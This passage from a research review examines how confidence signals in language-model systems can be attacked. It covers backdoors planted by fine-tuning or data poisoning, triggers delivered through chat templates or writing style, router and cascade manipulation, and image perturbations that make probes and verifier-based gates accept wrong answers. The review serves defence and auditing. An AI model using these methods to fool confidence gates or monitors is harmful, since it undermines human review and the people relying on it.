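The predicted tokens stayed mostly but not perfectly fixed. In LLaMA2 7B, the entropy neurons changed confidence with minimal effect on the predicted token. About 80% of the neurons' effect came through LayerNorm in LLaMA2 7B, GPT-2 Small and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, only 30% to 40% did, so the neurons must also act in other ways there. All these tests measured next-token prediction on ordinary text, not whether a model's answers to questions stayed the same.

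Later work supports the basic finding. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) identified the same neurons across several versions of GPT-2. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found internal features in the directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Some of these features changed entropy far more than a random feature did, while others had a negligible effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons also influence how much a model copies from its prompt. If they do, tampering with them could change answers as well.

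Lowering the confidence on the kidney question from 0.90 to 0.20 by this route alone would require the divisor to grow about 17-fold, which means adding a vector about 17 times as long as $h$. Entropy neurons could plausibly produce a mild loss of confidence, but one this large probably needs something more.

### Directions that raise and lower confidence

Researchers can also change a model's confidence by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found such a vector for the doubt a model expresses with words like "maybe". They took the model's average activations for questions it answered hesitantly and subtracted the average for questions it answered assertively. Adding the vector made answers more hesitant in all three models tested, and subtracting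 it made them more assertive. A vector computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

Changing the expressed confidence also changed the answers, because a model that expresses enough doubt eventually refuses to answer. When Ji and colleagues used the vector to make the wording match the model's actual uncertainty, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% on average, and its correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Mistral-7B's refusals rose from 7.8% to 21.2%.

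Numerical confidence can be steered too. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem without solving it. These are the average ratings, in per cent, on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU:

| Model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 | 60.0 | 97.9 |
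| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 48.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 66.6 | 77.0 |

The effect is large in two of the models and modest in Qwen2.5-7B. The answers were unaffected here only because the model gave them in a separate run without steering. When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same run, accuracy fell as the steering got stronger. The steering was also strong, with an added vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation.

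Miao and Ungar argue that accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions inside a language model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 0 means right angles. Random directions in a space with that many dimensions would give a similar figure. However, a different way of estimating the directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. The degree of separation therefore depends on the prompt and the method.

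Kumaran and colleagues needed a much smaller push, with vectors at most 6% as long as the activations, to change how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer. Between the strongest push towards low confidence and the strongest towards high, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it did answer fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but because it answered many more questions, wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%. These figures don't show whether its choice on any given question changed, because it answered different sets of questions in the two conditions.

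### Ordinary post-training also changes confidence

Developers also change a model's confidence, usually unintentionally, when they post-train it. They take a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text, and train it on example answers and on preferences between answers to make it a useful assistant. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. The largest relative increase in expected calibration error (ECE) was in Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 0.017 to 0.264.

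This isn't a clean example of changing confidence alone, because accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. Nor did all of the increase come directly from the new weights. For three models, Huang and colleagues also counted confident errors when the post-trained version received a plain prompt without the usual chat format:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
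|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The counts don't really support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. With the plain prompt, the increase in confident errors over the base model was about half of the full increase in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. In LLaMA-3-8B, putting the same question in the chat format multiplied confident errors by about six with no change to the weights. The chat format resembles a trigger because it is fixed text around a question that shifts the model's confidence, although no attacker planted it.

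The loss function also affects confidence. Preference training raises the probability of favoured answers relative to rejected ones, and the standard loss doesn't limit the gap. Adding a limit reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard preference training, while scores on general reasoning tests stayed similar.

Entropy neurons don't seem to explain these shifts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, in base and post-trained models. They compared the neurons' output weights but not their activations, so post-training could still change confidence by making earlier layers activate the same neurons more or less strongly.

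*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides the clearest case of harmless training that changes a model's confidence but barely changes its answers. After Llama-3-8B was trained to state better calibrated confidence, its average stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.523 to 0.045, which implies an accuracy of about 35% before training and 36% after. The backdoor, however, changes token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

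### Why the backdoor may be easy to learn

Zeng and colleagues needed only 2,000 fine-tuning questions to implant the backdoor. The training target is simple, since it is nearly the same flat distribution for every triggered question. It is also plausible that the model could already adjust its confidence, so training only had to link that ability to the trigger. No published work appears to have tested this explanation by examining the inside of a model with a confidence backdoor.

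Some of the evidence suggests that the backdoor does more than raise the temperature. Changing only the temperature can't alter a greedy answer, but the text trigger lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 11 points. The training target also makes all the other options equally likely, which raising the temperature does only as the temperature approaches infinity. At a temperature of 8 in the first table, B is still nearly three times as likely as F.

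The method that Stolfo and colleagues used on entropy neurons could help show how a backdoor lowers confidence. A researcher who has the trigger could run the backdoored model on a triggered question while holding the divisor in the final normalisation step at the value it takes without the trigger. If confidence returned to normal, the backdoor would be working mainly through that divisor, as entropy neurons do. If confidence stayed low, the trigger would be changing the relative sizes of the logits, and the answer would be more likely to change.

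## Who could plant such a backdoor and what it does to a system that relies on confidence

To use a confidence backdoor, an attacker has to change a model's weights and then get the trigger into the inputs of a working system. A company that publishes fine-tuned models can easily change the weights, and so can the operator of the system. Changing them by planting text in training data is harder. A user who wants answers from a more expensive model can't change the weights, but can sometimes lower a model's confidence through the input alone.

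### Suppliers of fine-tuned models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the result as an improved version. The supplier controls the training data and the loss function, which is all that the method of Zeng and colleagues requires. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. It trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

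Planting a backdoor this way costs very little. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports planting the same one in five open models of 8 to 117 billion parameters. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30. Each model fixed security bugs correctly in every test, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, it also inserted an extra line, which was harmless in this case. This happened in all 613 tests on kernel code, 463 of which used files absent from the training data, and in none of the 328 tests on other code. The trigger was the subject matter, so searching for a special word would not reveal it.

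Mada works for AISLE, which sells protection against such models, and has an interest in alarming results. But others report similar costs. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment by the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear. In about an hour and for less than $100, she trained an open model to write vulnerable code, using ten examples. Both experiments changed the text a model writes. Nobody seems to have published a test of a subject-matter trigger that changes only confidence, though Mada's 2,500 training examples are close to the 2,000 questions that Zeng and colleagues needed.

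Getting the trigger into real inputs is harder than the published attack success rates suggest. Zeng and colleagues put all their triggers in the instructions or the wording around the question, which the operator normally writes. An outsider who only submits cases couldn't set off that backdoor unless the operator had copied a prompt the supplier recommended.

A supplier could instead train the model to react to something in the cases themselves. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, describe such an attack on a company whose assistant handles incoming emails, support tickets and uploaded documents. The attacker publishes the model, waits for the company to adopt it, and then sends an ordinary-looking email with a few sentences in the writing style that triggers the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know what the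 company will use the model for. With the most reliable style, the backdoor worked on at least 97% of triggered inputs in uses that the training hadn't covered, and misfired on at most 2.5% of ordinary ones. Here too the effect was a fixed piece of text in the reply, not a change in confidence.

Some trigger styles, such as legal or informal language, occur in everyday documents. A backdoor with one of those triggers could activate without the attacker doing anything further, but the attacker would find it hard to control which inputs activated it.

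### People who poison training data

A poisoner only needs to get text into a data set that someone else will train on. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

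Poisoning a web-scale data set can be cheap. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. The cost of placing text in a language model's training data may be quite different.

These figures don't directly apply to backdoors that change confidence. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents made models produce gibberish, and they measured it during and right after pretraining, before any training to turn the models into assistants. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

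In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive clean post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 500,000 documents, to make the models run a malicious command when a trigger appeared. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into the input. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Clean prompts almost never set off the backdoor.

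Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts. That makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. But a confidence gate usually scores each case once, so the success rate per attempt would matter more, and it can only be lower. The file path result is still worrying, because the victim's own files supply the trigger. If the same held for confidence, the name of a hospital or bank in a document header could serve as a trigger, and nobody would have to insert it.

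Whether poisoned data alone can plant a confidence backdoor is an open question. The poisoner can't add a KL divergence term to someone else's loss function, but in principle doesn't need to, because a model trained on inconsistent labels learns to spread its probability over several options. Rabanser and colleagues mention flipping labels and adding noise as possible ways to lower confidence, but expect these to be harder to control and more likely to reduce accuracy. They also cite a 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned training data made image classifiers abstain on many inputs.

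Pretraining looks like the least promising place for such an attack, because ordinary post-training changes token probabilities so much. Fine-tuning data is more vulnerable. *PoisonForge* (2026) considers a developer who downloads an unchecked data set from a public repository, where ten poisoned examples make up about 1% of the data. Stated confidence may also be an easier target than token probability because it is text, and the poisoning experiments show that a few examples can teach a model to produce chosen text under chosen conditions.

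### No known case outside research

No one appears to have found a confidence backdoor outside research. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning of any kind in widely used open models. It adds that the industry has no reliable way to check, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

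People do publish malicious models. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The attackers had hidden malware at the end of the model file or tampered with the chat template, a small script in the file that formats every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), three of the templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a common two-word phrase.

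A confidence backdoor consists only of slightly different weights, so a scan for hidden programs and altered templates would not find it. A supplier could still use a template to insert a trigger into chosen cases, because a template that comes with the model can add text to a prompt without the user seeing it.

### The damage in numbers

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases and its model gets 1,000 of them wrong. The gate accepts 8,000 answers, of which 240 (3%) are wrong, and refers the other 2,000 cases to people. The model got 760 (38%) of the referred cases wrong.

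Suppose a trigger appears in a random 5% of cases, 500 in all, and always pushes confidence across the threshold without changing the answer. Without the trigger, the gate would accept the answers in 400 of these cases and refer the other 100.

| | Referred | Accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2,000 | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% |
| Confidence lowered | 2,400 | 7,600 | 228 | 3.0% |
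| Confidence raised | 1,900 | 8,100 | 278 | 3.4% |
| Confidence raised, only on cases that the gate would refer | 1,500 | 8,500 | 430 | 5.1% |

The model's accuracy over the 10,000 cases is 90% in every row.

Lowering confidence increases the reviewers' work by a fifth. If they make no mistakes, they also catch 12 errors that the gate would have let through, so the service becomes slightly more accurate but considerably more expensive. If the service has staff for only 2,000 reviews, either 400 cases wait or each case gets a sixth less time.

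Raising confidence avoids 100 reviews and lets through 38 more errors, an increase of 16%. All the extra errors come from the 500 triggered cases, where the service now accepts every answer and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 3%. In the last row, the attacker can predict which cases the gate would refer and puts the trigger only in those, which adds 190 errors. Raised confidence is also harder to notice, because a fall from 2,000 referrals to 1,900 could pass for a week of easier cases, while a jump to 2,400 would probably lead someone to investigate. The last two rows are hypothetical, since Zeng and colleagues only lowered confidence.

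In medicine, raising a model's confidence is more dangerous than lowering it, because doctors no longer review the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. In the hospital study of a diagnostic agent, the gate accepted 3 wrong diagnoses and referred the other 49 to doctors. An attack that raised confidence on every case would have let all 52 through. Lowering confidence also does harm, because it delays urgent cases and may mislead doctors, who can do worse when they know that a model has abstained.

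In content moderation, the attacker often writes the input and can easily include the trigger. Raising confidence helps the attacker only with posts that the model already misjudges, because the backdoor doesn't change the verdict. Lowering confidence can be more useful if the service automatically removes posts that the model confidently identifies as banned. The trigger then sends such a post to a reviewer instead, and it may stay online until someone looks at it. An attacker with many accounts can also flood the reviewers. If the trigger appeared in 20% of the 10,000 cases instead of 5%, referrals would rise from 2,000 to 3,600.

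In lending, a referral can itself harm applicants. It can mean weeks of delay and more paperwork, and some applicants will give up, which may be what the lender wants.

### An operator who makes chosen people look uncertain

Rabanser and colleagues describe an attack they call Mirage, in which they imagine a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender alters its model so that these applicants come out as "uncertain", then sends them into a long review. Regulators see few outright rejections, and the review looks like caution.

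The lender trains the model, so it has all the access it needs. It also doesn't need a trigger, because it can select targets by details already in their applications. In one experiment, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements.

Inside the chosen region, the training target is the flattened distribution derived earlier for the language-model backdoor, with a lead of ε = 1/(λ + 1). With $K$ options, the correct one gets probability ε + (1 − ε)/$K$ and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/$K$. The main experiments use ε from 0.10 to 0.20, which corresponds to λ from 9 down to 4.

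The table shows how large each region was, the confidence that the target implies for it, and accuracy on the whole test set before and after the attack:

| Task | Share of test set in the region | Target confidence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 5.31% | 0.43 | 97.62% | 97.58% |
| Image classification | 1.00% | 0.19 | 83.98% | 83.92% |
| Age estimation | 22.92% | 0.22 | 56.91% | 56.98% |
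| Loan repayment | 2.16% | 0.60 | 91.71% | 91.78% |
| Income prediction | 8.39% | 0.55 | 85.02% | 84.93% |

Accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 percentage points, and it was just as stable inside the regions. The loan and income tasks have only two options, so confidence in the chosen answer can't fall below 0.50. But a confidence of 0.60 is low enough for a gate with a threshold of 0.80 to refer everyone in the region.

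Suppose the targets are 5% of applicants in the service with 10,000 cases. Their referral rate would rise from 20% to 100%, but the overall rate would rise only from 20% to 24%. A regulator who compared referral rates between groups would notice the gap if they knew which groups to compare. The lender could reply that its model is less sure about these people. To rebut this, the regulator would have to check whether the model is right about them far more often than its confidence implies. The audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose is based on this check.

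A dishonest operator could also use simpler methods, such as writing a rule that refers the chosen applicants or falsifying the scores in its records. Altering the weights makes sense mainly when an outsider can inspect the rules and confirm that the scores come from the model.

Rabanser and colleagues tested small and medium-sized classifiers, none of them language models. A lender using a language model to read applications would have to make the model react to a description of a person instead of a range of numbers. Mada's coding models learned to recognise a subject from context, which suggests this is possible, but a model that reacts to the wrong applicants would be of little use to the lender.

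### A user who wants the expensive model

Users of a cascade who pay the same price whichever model answers have a reason to make the cheap model look unsure. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, show how they could do this with images. The attack puts a decorative-looking border, 16 pixels wide, around the picture and leaves the question unchanged. Liu and colleagues call the border a trigger, but the attack isn't a backdoor because it changes the input and not the model's weights.

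To design the border, the attacker needs logits from the cheap model or a related one, which are easy to get if the cheap model is open. The attacker doesn't need to know which confidence score the system uses or its threshold. Liu and colleagues took the cheap model's token probabilities on ordinary images, flattened them with a temperature of 3 or 4, and adjusted the border's pixels until the model's probabilities on bordered images came close to the flattened ones. One border then worked for new images and questions, and a border designed on one benchmark was almost as effective on two others.

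Liu and colleagues tested two pairs of models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, with three confidence scores. The figures below are averages on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images:

| Confidence score | Gemma, normal | Gemma, with border | Qwen, normal | Qwen, with border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Average token probability over the whole response | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
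| Word overlap between five sampled responses | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

All three scores fell, so switching from one to another would not have protected the system. For most threshold settings, nearly all bordered images went to the expensive model. A provider that expects to send 10% of questions there would make close to ten times as many expensive calls. Blurring the images instead had almost no effect, and telling the model in writing to doubt its answer had only a moderate effect.

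The attacker got better answers. With a threshold that normally sends 10% of questions to the expensive model, the accuracy of the whole system changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Gemma, normal | Gemma, with border | Qwen, normal | Qwen, with border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 59.7% |
| ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 94.9% |

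The MMBench test used only 117 questions, but the other two used 910 and 2,017, and the gain appears in all six comparisons.

The border probably did more than lower the cheap model's confidence. Under greedy decoding, the answer token is the most probable one. If its probability is 0.04 and there are four options, the option letters have at most 0.16 in total, so most of the probability must have gone to other tokens. The cheap model's answer may well have changed or become unreadable, but this doesn't matter to the attacker because the system discards it. A backdoor in the cheap model could serve the same purpose, and unlike the one Zeng and colleagues built, it wouldn't have to preserve the answer.

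Other systems use a router, which picks a model before any model answers, based on how difficult the question looks. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found short pieces of text that a user can add to almost any question to send it to the expensive model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers and didn't make the answers worse. A router's score is a prediction about the question rather than a measure of confidence in an answer, but both determine whether the system uses the expensive model.

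Rerouting in the other direction can be more dangerous. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, consider an attacker who steers a harmful request to a weaker model because it is less likely to refuse. In their tests, Mixtral 8x7B complied with 76% of 250 harmful prompts and GPT-4o with about 10%. Of the attacks they measured on four open routers, those that raised costs were the most successful. They also cite a news report that users of GPT-5 had made its router choose a faster and less secure model by asking for a quick reply. This is the closest thing to a real-world case of manipulating such a decision, and it required no technical skill or access to the weights.

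Text cascades are vulnerable too. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked systems in which a small verifier decides whether to accept the cheap model's answer. They added a string of text to each question, with one part designed to make the cheap model wrong and another to mislead the verifier. The attacker can choose how many of the resulting wrong answers to pass on to the expensive model. The two extremes look like this for a cascade that classifies news headlines:

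| | Accuracy | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 13.43 |
| Attack that keeps wrong answers at the cheap model | 23% | 7.26 |
| Attack that passes them to the expensive model | 63% | 22.45 |

The low-cost version cuts the system's bill by almost half but makes most of its answers wrong. An operator who monitored only spending would mistake this for an improvement.

Sun and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 84.6% and token cost rose by up to 148.9%. The accuracy figure is relative, since their tables list a drop from 78% to 21% as 73.1%. The attack is less severe when the attacker can't see inside the system. Text designed against open models reduced the accuracy of one cascade of commercial models from 93.5% to 76.0%, and the share of correct decisions by its verifier from 98.5% to 73.0%.

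Unlike a confidence backdoor, this attack changes the answers, so an accuracy test that included the added text would reveal it. The attack also shows that basing the decision on a separate verifier instead of the model's own confidence doesn't by itself make a system safe, because the verifier also reads the input the attacker wrote.

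## Choosing a confidence signal: how each kind stands up to attack

A deployer who doesn't trust token probabilities can base a gate on another signal, such as a probe, a separate verifier, the model's stated confidence, or agreement between repeated answers. Each of these has failed under at least one attack through the input. There is much less evidence on planted backdoors, because the only known confidence backdoor in a language model targets token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. For most other signals, a deployer can only judge the backdoor risk by analogy.

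### Early attacks on image classifiers

A filter that rejects inputs with high uncertainty can miss attacks designed to keep uncertainty low. Such filters can catch other attacks because altering an image to fool a classifier often raises the classifier's uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) recounts how one filter caught 96% of altered images and wrongly rejected only 1% of normal ones. A later attack that also kept uncertainty low got past the same filter 98% of the time, though it had to change the images a great deal.

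Galil and El-Yaniv used the correct labels to lower a classifier's confidence on right predictions and raise it on wrong ones, without changing the predicted class. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, this attack defeated the classifier's own probabilities, ensembles of several networks, a network trained to abstain, and dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

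Ledda and colleagues tested only attacks that make a classifier look more certain. They allowed predictions to change, but accuracy didn't fall under the two attacks they designed to reduce uncertainty. The more effective of these pushed the network's output further towards the class it already predicted. Ensembles did worst, despite their reputation for accuracy. The variance between five networks fell to about 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 for dropout. In another test, they mixed familiar images with images of classes absent from the training data and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. An uncertainty-based gate then began to reject the familiar images first.

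### Token probabilities and probes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked models that write answers to questions about pictures. They tested four open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters on three benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attacker has the model's weights, controls the picture, and may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Within that limit, the attacker searches for the picture that moves the confidence score furthest while the answer stays identical. On one measure of visual similarity, the change is comparable to cropping two pixels and resizing, though people who look closely can notice it in a minority of pictures.

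The study covers seven confidence signals. One is the token probability of the answer. Two are standard probes that read the model's activations, one at the end of the question and the other at the end of the answer. Two measure how stable the answer is under small disturbances to the activations. Another combines the individual signals, and the last is a probe tied more closely to the answer's wording.

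In the more severe version of the attack, the attacker knows which answers are right, and lowers confidence on those and raises it on the wrong ones. The table shows the range of median AUROCs over the three benchmarks:

| Model | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
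| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.44 |

An AUROC near zero means almost every wrong answer gets higher confidence than almost every right one. The AUROC ended below 0.5 for 83 of the 84 combinations of signal, model and benchmark.

The one exception has a simple explanation. In some of the pairs that AUROC compares, the right and the wrong answer have the same wording, such as "yes" to two different pictures. If $w$ is the share of such pairs, then

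$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

where the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs within each group of pairs. For Molmo on a yes-or-no benchmark, $w$ was 0.525. The probe tied to the answer's wording scored 0.567 on pairs with the same answer and 0.467 on the rest, which gives 0.520 overall. The attack couldn't move this probe far enough to mix up the right and wrong answers that shared a wording. But 0.520 is about as good as guessing, so the probe resisted the attack without remaining useful.

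Attackers rarely know which answers are right. In the last column of the table, the attacker assumes that high-confidence answers are right and low-confidence ones are wrong, then pushes each score the other way. Reversing a whole ranking turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, because every correctly ordered pair becomes incorrectly ordered. This attack can therefore do more damage to a more informative signal. The measured AUROCs, between 0.26 and 0.46, fell short of a full reversal but were all below chance. They cover only the two standard probes, the only signals for which the researchers had separate data to decide what counts as high confidence.

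### Limiting changes to the whole output distribution

Preserving the answer under greedy decoding only preserves the top token at each step. The attack might work by rearranging the probabilities of all the other tokens, so a probe would be detecting a real change in the output probabilities. To check this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited the KL divergence between the attacked and original distributions at every token of the answer. With a limit of 0.2 nats, 62% of the attack's effect on the answer-end probe remained on average, and the probe's AUROC was still below 0.5 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. For the question-end probe, 69% of the effect remained.

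A limit of 0.2 nats isn't very strict. On the kidney question, it would let A's probability fall from 0.90 to roughly 0.65, enough to fail a gate with a threshold of 0.80. A limit of 0.05 nats would let it fall only to about 0.78. At that limit, the surviving effect dropped to 36%, and three of the four models moved back towards chance. Much of the attack therefore depends on changes in the output distribution.

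The Gemma results are the strongest evidence that an attack can make a probe wrong without noticeably changing the model's outputs. At 0.2 nats, Gemma's sampled answers varied no more than they would have without an attack, yet 83% to 93% of the attack's effect on confidence remained.

### Probes trained to resist the attack

An obvious response is to include attacked pictures in a probe's training data. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this for all twelve combinations, varying the emphasis on robustness. They decided in advance that a probe would count as successful if it reached an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and, on clean pictures, beat a score based only on the answer's wording.

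No probe performed well both on clean pictures and under attack. For Gemma on the yes-or-no benchmark, the probe with the least emphasis on robustness had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean pictures and 0.061 under attack. Putting the most emphasis on robustness raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean pictures. The probe that came closest, for LLaVA, had an AUROC of 0.755 on clean pictures and 0.536 under attack.

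These probes read the activations of a model that doesn't change. If the attack can shift the activations that carry information about correctness, the probes can become robust only by ignoring them. Retraining the model itself might work better, but the study didn't test this.

### A gate that did worse than no gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the combined signal in the gate experiment mentioned earlier, in which attacks made the gate accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. With InternVL on the yes-or-no benchmark, half of all answers were right, so accepting everything would give 50% accuracy. Of the answers the gate accepted, 74.4% were right on clean pictures, but only 18.2% were right under attack.

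The researchers then adjusted the results for each model's normal error rate. The attacked gate did worse than no gate in 8 of the 12 combinations when the attacker had designed the pictures to move token probability, and in all 12 when the attacker had aimed them at the gate itself. The first result also shows that an attack on one signal can carry over to another, so a deployer who switches from token probabilities to a probe may not gain much protection.

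An attacker who pushes every score above the threshold makes the gate accept every answer, which is the same as having no gate. To do more damage, the attacker must treat right and wrong answers differently, which requires knowing or guessing which are which. Raising only the scores of wrong answers is enough, because a gate normally rejects some right answers too. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and the gate accepts 40 of those. If the attacker gets all 50 wrong answers accepted, only 40 of the 90 accepted answers are right, or 44%, compared with 50% without a gate.

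### Would a backdoor fool a probe too?

No published work seems to have tested a probe against a planted backdoor, but one experiment in the image study makes it plausible that a backdoor could work. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how the attack shifted the model's activations, then added that shift directly while the model processed the original picture. The answer-end probe's reading fell in all four models, by 0.15 to 0.51 on average. A random shift of the same size had a much smaller effect or almost none. The attack's shift also lowered the reading when the picture was plain grey, so the effect doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

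An attacker who can change the weights could try to train a model to produce such a shift whenever a trigger appears. But a model's supplier usually won't know what probe a customer will build, and Zeng and colleagues' training acted only on the final probabilities. A probe that reads earlier layers might therefore still work on triggered inputs. A researcher could check this with fairly little compute by training probes at several layers of a model with a known confidence backdoor.

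### A separate verifier

A verifier doesn't share the answering model's activations, so an attack on one need not affect the other. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with twelve pairs of models, in which the second model saw the picture, the question and the first model's answer and judged whether the answer was right. They gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier:

| What the attacker can use | Verifier's average AUROC |
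|---|---|
| Nothing (clean pictures) | 0.655 |
| The answering model only | 0.571 |
| Also the verifier's accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Also the verifier's scores | 0.480 |
| Also the verifier's weights | 0.287 |

The attack did limited damage without access to the verifier, whereas the answering model's own signal had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same pictures. Seeing only the verifier's decisions didn't help the attacker, and the difference between 0.571 and 0.601 is within the margin of error. Seeing its scores did help, so a service that shows those scores to users makes an attack easier. An attacker with the verifier's weights could damage its signal about as much as an internal one. AUROC fell to 0.223 in the nine pairs where the attacker could calculate each pixel's effect exactly.

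These verifiers were poor even before any attack. Their average of 0.655 is well below the 0.72 to 0.83 of the internal signals, and in two of the twelve pairs the verifier was no better than guessing on clean pictures. A better verifier should also be harder to attack. When the attacker could see only the verifier's decisions, it couldn't reverse about half of them, mostly those made with the highest confidence. The attacker typically needed 52 to 63 queries to reverse a verdict for the first time against weaker verifiers, compared with 132 against the strongest.

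A separate verifier should have a further advantage against a planted backdoor, because a trigger has no special effect on a model without the backdoor. The verifier could still score an answer correctly when the first model's confidence is wrong, as long as the two don't come from the same supplier or share the same fine-tuned weights. No published test seems to confirm this advantage. Text aimed at the verifier itself can still mislead it, as it did in the cascades that Sun and colleagues attacked.

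### Limits of the image attack

The attacker has to work out the attack separately for each picture and model. A picture designed against one model lowered that model's token-probability AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76, but lowered another model's by at most 0.05. A single pattern added to every picture had hardly more effect than random noise. The border that Liu and colleagues designed did work on new pictures, but they didn't require the cheap model's answer to stay the same. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker does the work during training, and one trigger then works on many inputs.

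The results are also less clear for long answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues prompted three of the models to reason before answering, and used Molmo's naturally longer answers. These are the AUROCs of the two standard probes under attack:

| Model | Question-end probe | Answer-end probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Molmo | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| InternVL and LLaVA | 0.58–0.62 | 0.58–0.62 |

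The probes for InternVL and LLaVA stayed above chance, and none of the properties the researchers examined, including model size and type, explains why. But the answer-end probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.69 on these answers before any attack, so it would make a weak gate even where it still worked after the attack. The AUROC of token probability fell sharply in all four models, to as low as 0.08.

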